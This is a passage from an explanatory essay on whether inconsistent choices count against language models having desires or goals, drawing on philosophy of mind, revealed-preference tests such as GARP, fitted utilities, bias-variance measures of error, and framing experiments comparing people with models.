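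For the most capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not improve the predictions. They also stayed accurate for a style of question, and even a setting, that the researchers had left out when fitting their method. The predictions were less accurate for weaker models. Some of these models' contradictory answers seemed to reflect one underlying belief, but on numerical scales that didn't match, as when someone calls an event 60 per cent likely and then turns down a bet that would be favourable at that probability. This is good evidence that inconsistent answers can come from a stable state. But the state is a belief, and the researchers often specified the stakes in the question, so the result supports claims about desires only indirectly.

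### Minimal rationality and the Cohen–Stich dispute

Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) that perfect coherence is impossible for any finite mind. Suppose a computer tests 138 independent beliefs for consistency by checking every combination of true and false. Even if it checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, it would need about as long as the universe has existed. Cherniak therefore required only that an agent perform some of the actions that suit its beliefs and desires, make some of the obvious inferences, and sometimes remove contradictions it comes across. Dana qualifies easily, and so does an assistant that drops an argument after finding that the figures contradict it. "Some" is vague, but Cherniak's point is that the requirement lies between none and all, as do most of the disputed cases.

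Around the same time, philosophers argued about whether experiments could show that people are irrational. In one well-known problem, 85 per cent of a city's taxis are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80 per cent of the time says that the taxi in an accident was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at about 80 per cent, but Bayes' theorem gives 41 per cent, since $0.15 \times 0.8 = 0.12$, $0.85 \times 0.2 = 0.17$ and $0.12/0.29 \approx 0.41$.

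L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that such results cannot show irrationality. He claimed that a theory of good reasoning has to start from ordinary people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound, because we have nothing more basic to use. A theory of people's underlying competence at reasoning draws on the same intuitions, so that competence cannot fall short of the standard. In his view, the experiments reveal slips in performance, gaps in education, or the experimenter's own mistakes. Cohen thought people given the taxi problem could reasonably ignore the proportion of blue taxis in the city because it has little bearing on the cause of this particular accident.

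Stephen Stich thought that experiments could show people to be irrational. He and Richard Nisbett had pointed out that some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a run of reds makes black more likely, even after careful reflection. If considered intuitions set the standard, the fallacy is good reasoning for those people, which is hard to believe. Cohen could appeal to the intuitions of better-informed people, but then the standard no longer comes from the competence of the people in the experiment, and their competence might be faulty.

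Stich's position seems stronger, and it supports the reply from human inconsistency. If people who plainly want things can have faults even in their underlying competence to reason, then faulty reasoning in a model is weak evidence that it wants nothing. On Cohen's position, a critic can say that people have a sound competence beneath their errors and challenge the defender to find one in models. There are some signs of one. When Ajayi and colleagues let the smallest version of GPT-5.4 reason before choosing, the share of its series that passed their test rose from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent. This is roughly what we would expect if many of the failures were slips, though over 40 per cent of the series still failed.

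### Dispositions and inner states

On a dispositional theory, a desire is a tendency to act. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The tendency has to hold over a range of circumstances, but one need not act on it every time. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies this theory to language agents in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent is a language model with a written description of its goals and a running record of its observations. One agent, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and built the answers into the plan. Little connects these conversations apart from the party.

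Eric Schwitzgebel includes more in the pattern. He treats a belief as a whole profile of tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways, and someone who has only part of the profile is an in-between case. One of his examples is a driver who has read that a bridge is closed but keeps heading for it out of habit. Schwitzgebel thinks we should describe what the driver does and does not do, and stop looking for a yes or no answer to whether he believes the bridge is closed. If we extend this to desire, Dana is an in-between case of wanting to quit. The assistant might be one too, though its rankings have little to do with why. If it feels nothing, it would lack part of the profile even if it were perfectly consistent. Some philosophers go further and say that to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that a person could act from duty with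 no pleasure.

Representational theories treat desires as internal states. On Jerry Fodor's theory, an agent wants something if it has a state that represents that outcome and drives its behaviour in the right way. These states must interact more or less as reasons do, so that wanting coffee and believing that the café sells it leads to walking there. This requires only modest coherence, since two such states can still conflict. Dana can have one state that drives her to the clinic and another that drives her to the shop. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also questioned Dennett's link between desire and rationality in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?* If they are right, how rational people are is a question for psychology.

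A representational theorist would look inside the assistant for a state that encodes "argue for the malaria charity" and check whether it steers the writing, much as researchers have searched a coding model for a state that encodes the next job. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think questions about models will be easier to settle on representational theories than on interpretive ones, because researchers have full access to the network. They add that if a state guides behaviour under one prompt but not another, it may not count as a belief or desire.

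### Coherence within a pursuit and across a life

Only the decision-theoretic ideal requires all of an agent's choices to fit one ranking, which we can call global coherence. The other theories require the choices within a single pursuit to mostly fit one aim, which we can call local coherence. Davidson also requires the agent to make sense more broadly, but not to have a single ranking. Dana's attempt to quit is locally coherent because the patches, the clinic and the discarded packets all serve it. Her smoking is locally coherent too, since spending money, carrying a lighter and walking to the shop all serve it. Both pursuits are easy to recognise even though they conflict.

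Like Dana, the assistant is locally coherent and globally incoherent, but Dana's two desires affect each other. Her wish to quit makes her smoke less, feel worse about smoking and plan around it. The assistant's two rankings may never interact, because one exists while it writes the article and the other while it writes the forum post, and no conversation contains both. It is therefore reasonable to credit the assistant with a goal within each task, but this does not support the claim that the underlying model wants money to go to the malaria charity. Asking for the article and the post in one conversation would help test that claim, since an assistant with an aim of its own should notice the clash and do something about it.

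*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that a model can be consistent by one measure and unstable by another. In an experiment that compared what models said they preferred with what they did, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 responded consistently across different conditions, while the older Sonnet 3.7 did not. But when the researchers reworded questions without changing their meaning, none of the three models gave stable reports about itself. An observer who saw only one of these results would therefore misjudge how consistent Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 are.

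### Philosophers on language models

Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models have robust dispositions to act, and find the evidence suggestive. One example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. GPT-3 tended to propose higher offers after it had played the responding role, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. Coding agents are a stronger example, because they break a job into parts, run tests and change the plan when something fails.

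They also give three reasons for caution. Users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and the model's tendencies may be a patchwork left by different stages of training and different instructions. The first two are fairly weak. Employers set many of their employees' goals, and a goal that lasts an hour is still a goal. The Smallville agents also kept memories from one day to the next. The third is more serious, because an observer might predict the behaviour better from the separate tendencies than from any goal. Goldstein and Levinstein leave the question open.

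In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and goals. They answer lists of its failures with the parity reply. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and wander off mid-conversation, but they still want things. Cappelen and Dever then consider three ways a critic could make the objection more precise.

The first objection is that models fail too often. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but only 33 per cent when given the mother and asked for the child. Cappelen and Dever reply that people probably show some of the same gap, and that newer models improve. The second objection is that some failures are too strange. In the puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and some grain across a river, ChatGPT gave the usual many-trip solution even when the boat could hold everything.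 When Cappelen and Dever told it to read carefully, it put everything in the boat, which suggests that its mistake was like an inattentive student's. The third objection is that models fail at easy tasks in normal conditions. They reply that normal conditions for a model depend on its training, just as we misjudge a hollow mask because we evolved among faces that bulge outwards.

The third reply is the riskiest, because if any failure can be blamed on abnormal conditions, no failure can be evidence against a goal. Cappelen and Dever say they do not want to excuse every failure, and they can avoid doing so by predicting where a model will fail before testing it there. They also support the claim that models have goals by quoting Claude's list of its wants. This is weak evidence, because Claude learned from human descriptions of wanting. Their better example is a chess position in which ChatGPT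 can choose whether to play to win or to lose, and then play accordingly.

Goldstein objects that human errors and language model errors have different explanations. We explain human irrationality as a tendency to pursue what we want, plus particular biases that interfere with that pursuit. A language model's errors have a simpler explanation, which is that it follows its token probabilities. On his view, interpretive theories therefore give us less reason to credit it with desires, even if people and models fail equally often.

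This explanation applies to everything the model does, including its successes, so it cannot by itself show that the successes lack a goal. Christian List argues similarly in *Can AI systems have free will?* that neurons and chemistry explain a voter's movements, but political scientists still need her preferences to explain her vote. Goldstein's objection would be stronger if someone could predict a coding agent's next ten steps more easily from its probabilities than from its task, but at present nobody can predict them from the probabilities without running the model.

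List takes inconsistent answers seriously as evidence that a model lacks stable beliefs and desires. He replies that training a system to predict text may still produce internal states that play those roles, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. He considers it largely an empirical matter whether training has done so. Unlike Dennett, he treats success with the intentional stance as a sign of agency and not as what agency consists in, much as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive. On this view, inconsistency counts against a desire only to the extent that we would expect consistency if the desire were present. The assistant's two rankings are therefore good evidence that the model has no settled preference between the charities, but almost no evidence about whether it is trying to finish the article.

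## Measuring the consistency of choices in people and models

If inconsistency is evidence against a goal only where we would otherwise expect consistency, it helps to know how consistent people are. Economists have measured this for decades by offering people goods at varying prices, and since 2023 they have given the same tasks to language models. AI researchers have also fitted utilities to a model's choices and measured how its errors vary between attempts.

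### Revealed preference

A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket would have cost less, she reveals that she likes the first more, assuming she always prefers more to less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions among such choices. If her choices rank basket x at least as high as basket y, directly or through a chain of other baskets, she must never buy y when x would have cost less. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when a single utility function that always ranks more above less could have produced all of them.

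Suppose apples cost 1 and pears cost 2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 pears for 10. The next week apples cost 2 and pears cost 1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears, again for 10. In the first week, the second basket would have cost $4 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 8$. In the second week, the first basket would also have cost 8. Each week she chose her basket over the other week's, although the other would have left her 2 in change, so no single ranking fits both choices.

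Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious such a contradiction is. It makes the test more lenient by counting a basket $x_s$ as passed up only if it would have cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent on the basket $x_t$ that she bought at prices $p_t$:

$$p_t \cdot x_s \le e\,(p_t \cdot x_t)$$

The index is the largest $e$ at which her choices do not contradict each other, and it is 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper. In the example, the contradiction remains while 8 is less than $10e$, or $e$ is above 0.8, so the index is 0.8. This means, roughly, that she could have done as well with 20 per cent less money.

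The index does not account for her reasons. She may have baked a pear tart one week and an apple pie the next, in which case she wasted nothing. A very simple rule can also produce a perfect score. A shopper who always spends half her money on each fruit scores 1 at any prices, whether or not she has thought about it.

People usually score fairly high on consistency. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, collected average scores from earlier experiments and found a range of 0.81 to 0.99, with a mean of 0.918. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025), the average was 0.941, but only 28.2 per cent of participants completed 22 rounds of an easy task without contradicting themselves (violating GARP). Random choice rarely produces scores this high, since only 1.5 per cent of simulated random choosers scored above 0.9.

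Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, sets of 25 decisions in which it divided 100 points between two goods. The decisions covered four domains, which were risk, rewards now or later, sharing with another person, and food. The model's average consistency score was at least 0.997 in every domain, while people who did the same tasks averaged between 0.963 and 0.985. The preferences that Chen and colleagues fitted to the model's choices imply that it put more than half its points on whichever good was cheaper, so it wasn't just splitting them evenly.

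However, GPT-3.5 became less consistent when the researchers changed how they presented the choices. When they wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" rather than "1 point = X units", its average consistency score for sharing fell from 0.997 to 0.698. When they offered 11 ready-made options instead of a free choice, its average for food fell from 0.999 to 0.780. Both changes also made people less consistent, but the drops were smaller. The reply from human inconsistency is therefore right that people make the same kind of error as GPT-3.5, but it underestimates how much larger the model's errors were.

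*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the domains with four newer models. The table shows average scores from both studies.

| Chooser | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 | 0.980 | 0.967 |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| GPT-3.5 with reworded prices, 2023 | 0.901 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 2025 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
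| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2025 | 0.953 | 0.968 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more consistent than people in both domains, while the small Llama model was less consistent than people about risk. Putting all 25 decisions into one prompt lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen but did not affect the two larger models. This suggests that some of GPT-3.5's fragility was a weakness of early or small models, though some fragility may remain in newer ones. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices were highly transitive and made economic sense, but that models were less reliable at ignoring features that should make no economic difference.

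The evidence on assigned roles conflicts. Wang and colleagues told the models to act as, for example, a man, an elderly person or a mathematician, and found no significant effect on consistency. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites a later study by Wen, in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" and "economist" made models comply with GARP substantially less often. Andrews recommends keeping the role fixed within each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree. This makes sense for measuring the consistency of a role, but it doesn't test whether the model has preferences that survive a change of role.

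Models do worse on moral questions. In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2025) gave 39 models 161 rounds of the same five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each round, a model had to pick from 100 combinations of answers, which forced it to trade agreement on one question against agreement on another. A model passed if it was more consistent than 95 per cent of simulated random choosers facing the same options. Only seven models passed. About two would have passed by luck if all 39 had answered at random, so some of the consistency is probably real, but most of the models failed an undemanding test. The restricted options may have forced even a consistent model to make some inconsistent choices.

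### Utilities fitted to a model's choices

Budget tasks cover a narrow range of goods. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead had models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that ranged from receiving a ceramic coffee mug to physicists discovering a new fundamental particle. They gave a model each sampled pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then looked for utilities that would explain these frequencies.

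Their method is a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. On each occasion, the chooser in effect draws a utility for both outcomes from two bell curves and picks the higher. The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

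where $\Phi$ turns a distance, measured in standard deviations, into a probability. If x is 1 unit better on average and both spreads are 1, the chooser picks x about 76 per cent of the time. If both spreads are 0.5, that rises to about 92 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues tested the fitted utilities on comparisons they had left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted the preferred outcome 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50.3 per cent for a program answering at random. Across 23 models, the predictions were generally more accurate for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation about 0.76). The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes tested. The researchers conclude that models develop value systems as they grow.

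These results count against the idea that larger models' preferences are just noise. They also weaken Goldstein's claim that next-word prediction makes cycles inevitable across separate conversations, because each of these answers was an independent sample. But comparing a model's answers with random ones does not show how consistent it is relative to a person. The method also averages over the order of the options. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome ten times out of 20, so the analysis will treat its position bias as indifference.

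*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes the assumption that a language model has one ranking plus noise, and argues that several rankings predict its choices better. In one example, a traffic dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B tends to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly tends to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model can produce this pattern, because it gives each option one average, and three averages cannot each be higher than the next in a circle.

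The paper's main statistical test is less decisive against Mazeika and colleagues than this example is. The test checks whether a chooser that usually picks i over j and j over k also picks i over k at least as reliably as it makes either of those choices. A single ranking guarantees this stricter condition only if the noise is equally large for every outcome. In Mazeika and colleagues' version, each outcome has its own spread, so a single ranking can break the condition when the model is very unsure about k, but it still cannot produce the circle.

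A model with several preference rankings can, like a committee, choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and still pursue a goal effectively whenever one ranking determines its choices. Utilities fitted to the model's choices are not enough to settle whether it pursues a goal, because they can change when the model is given a different task, and a high utility for an outcome does not establish that the model will work harder to bring it about.

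### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what happens when a model fails at a task. If it makes the same mistake every time, it might be pursuing the wrong goal. If it makes a different mistake each time, it probably isn't pursuing any goal through those mistakes. They split the error into a part that repeats, called bias, and a part that varies between attempts, called variance, and define error-incoherence as the share due to variance:

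$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

In one study, researchers ran models from 2025 at least 30 times per question on science problems, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Even on the same question, attempts that ran longer than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones but had more varied errors, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the result. In an extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

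Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, but an agent cannot average over actions it can't undo, such as deleting a file.

#### Why the share can mislead

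Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it doesn't show how large the error is. For example, each software repair either passes or fails a set of tests. If an agent passes a given test with probability $q$, its error on that test is $1-q$, which is the sum of a squared bias of $(1-q)^2$ and a variance of $q(1-q)$. Dividing the variance by the error gives $q$, so error-incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate.

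An agent that passes every test 99 per cent of the time therefore has an error of 0.01 and an error-incoherence of 0.99. One that passes every test 20 per cent of the time has an error of 0.80 and an error-incoherence of 0.20. The first is better at repairing software, and it is hard to believe that it is less directed at doing so. Two agents with the same error of 0.10 can also differ greatly in error-incoherence. An agent that passes every test 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9, while one that always passes nine tests in ten and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of 0.

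Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between its answers, and they acknowledge that this share can be higher in a model that has less error overall. Critics think the name still invites the wrong conclusion, since a broken program that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. They also say the paper's summary overemphasizes the cases in which larger models were less coherent, when in most of its experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. Another objection is that variation can be part of a good strategy, as it is in rock-paper-scissors.

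A repeated error also need not come from a wrong goal. A student who always forgets to carry the one makes the same error consistently without wanting the wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues measure error against the goal that the researchers set, so when variance makes up a high share of the error, that is some evidence that the model has no steady rival goal, but not evidence that it lacks the assigned one. An agent that usually repairs the program, and fails in a different way each time it doesn't, looks much like one that is trying to repair it and sometimes makes mistakes.

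#### The survey of intelligence and coherence

The paper also reports a small survey that its co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein first published in 2023 as *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Volunteers listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and organisations. Five people ranked them all by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Within each broad category (living creatures, organisations and AI models), the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence.

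If this is right, we should expect clever systems to be incoherent, and it would be odd to treat incoherence as a sign that they lack goals. However, the survey measured the opinions of a few scientists whom Sohl-Dickstein knew, and they largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. The survey question also combined several ideas, including how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A person with a job, two children and a garden has several aims but need not be undermining any of them. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may find the plans of intelligent creatures harder to follow and mistake this for incoherence.

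### Asking again, and pointing out the contradiction

People's answers to the same question also vary between attempts. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) held three to five sessions over up to two weeks, in which they asked 404 people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Six of the cases came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. People departed from their own most common answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often when the case involved more trade-offs.

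The upper figure represents more inconsistency than it seems to, because someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their own most common answer only about 34 to 38 per cent of the time over the six to ten repeats in the study. On the hardest cases, people were therefore about halfway between perfect stability and coin-tossing. Carelessness does not explain all of this inconsistency. When the researchers fitted a decision rule to each session's answers, the rules agreed less the further apart the sessions were, and some people came to rely on fewer of the patients' details. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) argues that variable choices do not by themselves show irrationality, either in people or in models.

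Someone who contradicts herself may still care about consistency and correct the contradiction once she sees it. To test this, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, offered people rules that would choose between lotteries for them. One such rule was transitivity, which chooses A over C for someone who has chosen A over B and B over C. About 85 per cent of participants wanted rules like this. Only about 10 per cent wanted reversed versions, such as one that would choose C over A in the same case, so participants were not simply accepting whatever the experimenters offered. Yet people who wanted a rule broke it in their own choices about as often as people who didn't.

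Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants the rule next to the choices that broke it. In 47 per cent of cases, people changed their choices to fit the rule, and in 13 per cent they gave up the rule. In just over a third, they kept both the rule and the choices that broke it, although they could see the contradiction and were free to remove it.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people, focused on one of the rules. They found good evidence that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, someone who picks A from A, B and C should also pick A from A and B. They found no such evidence for the simplest rule, that someone who chooses A over B should do so every time. They suggest that people may fail to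 recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to separate mistakes from deliberate departures, so the human standard is uncertain.

This weakens the possible argument that people differ from models because they repair their contradictions. People repaired them about half the time in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, and may do so only for some kinds of contradiction. A similar experiment on a model would also need the reversed rules, because a model that goes along with any apparent correction would otherwise appear to care about consistency.

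### What consistency on artificial choices shows about goals

A system can be perfectly consistent without having any goals. Suppose a program compares two sentences and picks whichever comes first alphabetically. Its choices never form a cycle or depend on the order of the options, and a fitted utility function will predict them almost perfectly, but the program isn't trying to bring anything about. Ajayi and colleagues' test would detect this, because improving the outcome a sentence describes does not move the sentence earlier in alphabetical order. Consistency is more informative when the choices depend on something that matters to the supposed goal.

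Andrews notes that passing GARP does not restrict which objective a system has, and that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. A perfect score on 25 budgets shows that some goal could explain the choices, but not which one, or whether the system acts on it anywhere else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the theory assumes a single agent facing real budgets, while tests on language models replace the budget with a prompt. If a model's choices come from several personas, the test assumes that there is a single chooser, which is the point in question.

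These tests may not measure a general trait in people. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* compared 1,055 people's choices in a laboratory task about risk with records of what they bought in shops, and found no correlation between how consistent they were in the two settings. Someone can choose inconsistently in an experiment and still reliably feed a family on a tight budget, but we would have to look at their purchases to find that out.

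## Choices that change between gain and loss wording

The best-known evidence that people's choices depend on wording comes from a question about an imaginary epidemic. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 Americans. Under programme A, "200 people will be saved". Programme B gave a one-third probability that all 600 would be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody would. A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under programme C, "400 people will die". Programme D gave a one-third probability that nobody would die and a two-thirds probability that all 600 would.

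A and C describe the same sure outcome, and B and D describe the same gamble. Yet 72 per cent of the first group chose A, while only 22 per cent of the second chose C, according to *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently had they read the other version.

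### Prospect theory

Both programmes save 200 people on average, and it is reasonable to prefer either one. The puzzle is why the preference changes. The leading explanation is Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further life saved adds a little less value than the one before, and each further death adds a little less harm. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, sets out how this produces the switch. If $v$ is the value a person places on an outcome, then

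$$v(200) > \tfrac{1}{3}\,v(600) \qquad\text{but}\qquad v(-400) < \tfrac{2}{3}\,v(-600)$$

Suppose value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so the sure option wins. In the other version, 400 certain deaths count as −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as −16.3, so the gamble wins. Prospect theory also includes loss aversion, the idea that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. But loss aversion does not cause this switch, since doubling the weight of every loss would double both values in the second comparison and the gamble would still win.

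Taken literally, the theory predicts that everyone will choose A and D. About a quarter of people did not, and Kühberger points out that the theory has no account of error to explain their choices.

Researchers have since repeated the experiment with many variations, and a meta-analysis by Kühberger found that the effect varied in size but did not disappear. The replications in *Online panels in social science research* found a smaller effect than the original. When the wording changed from gains to losses, the sure option's share fell from 73.7 to 41.0 per cent among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and from 63.7 to 37.1 per cent among attentive members of another panel. People who had seen the problem before were just as susceptible. A gap of about 30 points is therefore a better human benchmark than the original 50. That gap is an average, though, and may combine people who would always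 switch with people who never would.

### Mirrored gambles

Language models have shown framing effects since at least GPT-3. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) found that GPT-3 took the gamble more often when the problem mentioned deaths. Few studies since then have given people and models the same choices. The largest, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), tested 20 models and 360 Americans. Its commercial models, which date from 2025, fell into two clusters. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They usually chose the option with the better average payoff, and the order of the options and whether the choice involved gains or losses had little effect on them. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were highly sensitive to both.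 People were much closer to the reasoning models on both measures.

The finding about order is bad news for anyone who uses the parity reply to defend conversational models, because on these choices people largely lacked the models' weakness. The finding about gains and losses is harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues did not redescribe a single outcome. They turned wins into losses, so that an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 or a sure 3,500 became an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 3,500. A sensible chooser may well take the gamble in the first case and the sure loss in the second. Their score for consistency therefore rewards a choice that flips:

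$$1 - \left|\,p_{\text{gain}} - (1 - p_{\text{loss}})\,\right|$$

Here $p$ is how often the chooser picks a given option, and the score averages over the pairs of gambles. The original disease figures, 0.72 and 0.22 for the sure option, give a score of 0.94, which is almost perfect consistency. Someone who always chose the sure programme, and so ignored the wording, would score 0.

The formula also favours indecision, because a chooser who splits evenly among the losses cannot score below 0.5, while a decisive model can score 0. As a group, people chose almost at random among the losses. The study therefore gives good evidence that people resist order effects better than conversational models do, but much weaker evidence about framing effects in the strict sense. People also chose differently from reasoning models. The correlation with a perfect payoff-maximiser's choices was 0.14 for people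 and at least 0.86 for the leading reasoning models.

### The same outcomes in different words

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) stayed closer to the disease problem. It used four scenarios (an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), each with a gain version and a loss version. Models could sometimes read a few of seven cards before choosing, with details such as cost, timing and the worst case. The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and all answered without a reasoning step. The table shows how many percentage points more often the models chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

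| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |

Without cards, every model's choices shifted between gain and loss wording in the same direction as people's, and five of the six models had larger gaps than those in the online replications. The cards reduced most of the gaps, but most of the details they added counted against the gamble, so some models may have had more reasons to play safe without becoming less sensitive to wording. Paraphrasing the scenarios also changed one model's no-card gap by as much as 50 points.

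Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the scenarios to 198 students. When students had read no more than one card, they chose the safe option 69 per cent of the time under gain wording and 49 per cent under loss wording. This difference may reflect the topics rather than the wording, because students saw the outbreak and the fund only as gains, and the storm and the wildfire only as losses. The gain scenarios always came first, and students read fewer cards in later scenarios, perhaps because they were tired. Students also decided how many cards to read, so those who read more may have differed from the rest in other ways. Chandramouli and Gernand sensibly decline to compare this gap with the models'.

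Newer models' advice still changes with wording. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions such as whether to have a treatment or make an investment, and stated either the chance of success or the chance of failure. They tested seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The advice changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4 per cent of matched cases, but it reversed between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63 per cent. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no" when the scenario mentioned failure. Random variation explains little of this, because in a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed 7 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 34 per cent when it was opposite.

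Ge and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Ge and colleagues' study, it treated gains and losses nearly alike when choosing between gambles, but in about a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases, its advice changed with the wording. A model can choose between gambles by calculating the average payoff, but no calculation determines how cautious advice should be. Sensitivity to framing therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, and reasoning may help mostly when the answer can be calculated.

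### A shift in the opposite direction

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found the reverse of the usual human framing effect in seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The test used five framing items from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024). In each item, the model rates something described by a percentage that is worded positively or negatively, such as beef sold as 80 per cent lean or 20 per cent fat. No gambles are involved. People generally rate the positive version better, but all seven models rated it worse, by about two steps on average on a seven-step scale. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect.

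This is surprising, since Kraishan reports that earlier models leaned the same way as humans on the same benchmark. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, had tested 45 models on eight biases and found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than the others. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers has made them overcorrect. That could be right, but five items are very few, and a mistake in how the benchmark records each item's direction could also make every model look reversed. Someone should check the raw ratings before relying heavily on the result.

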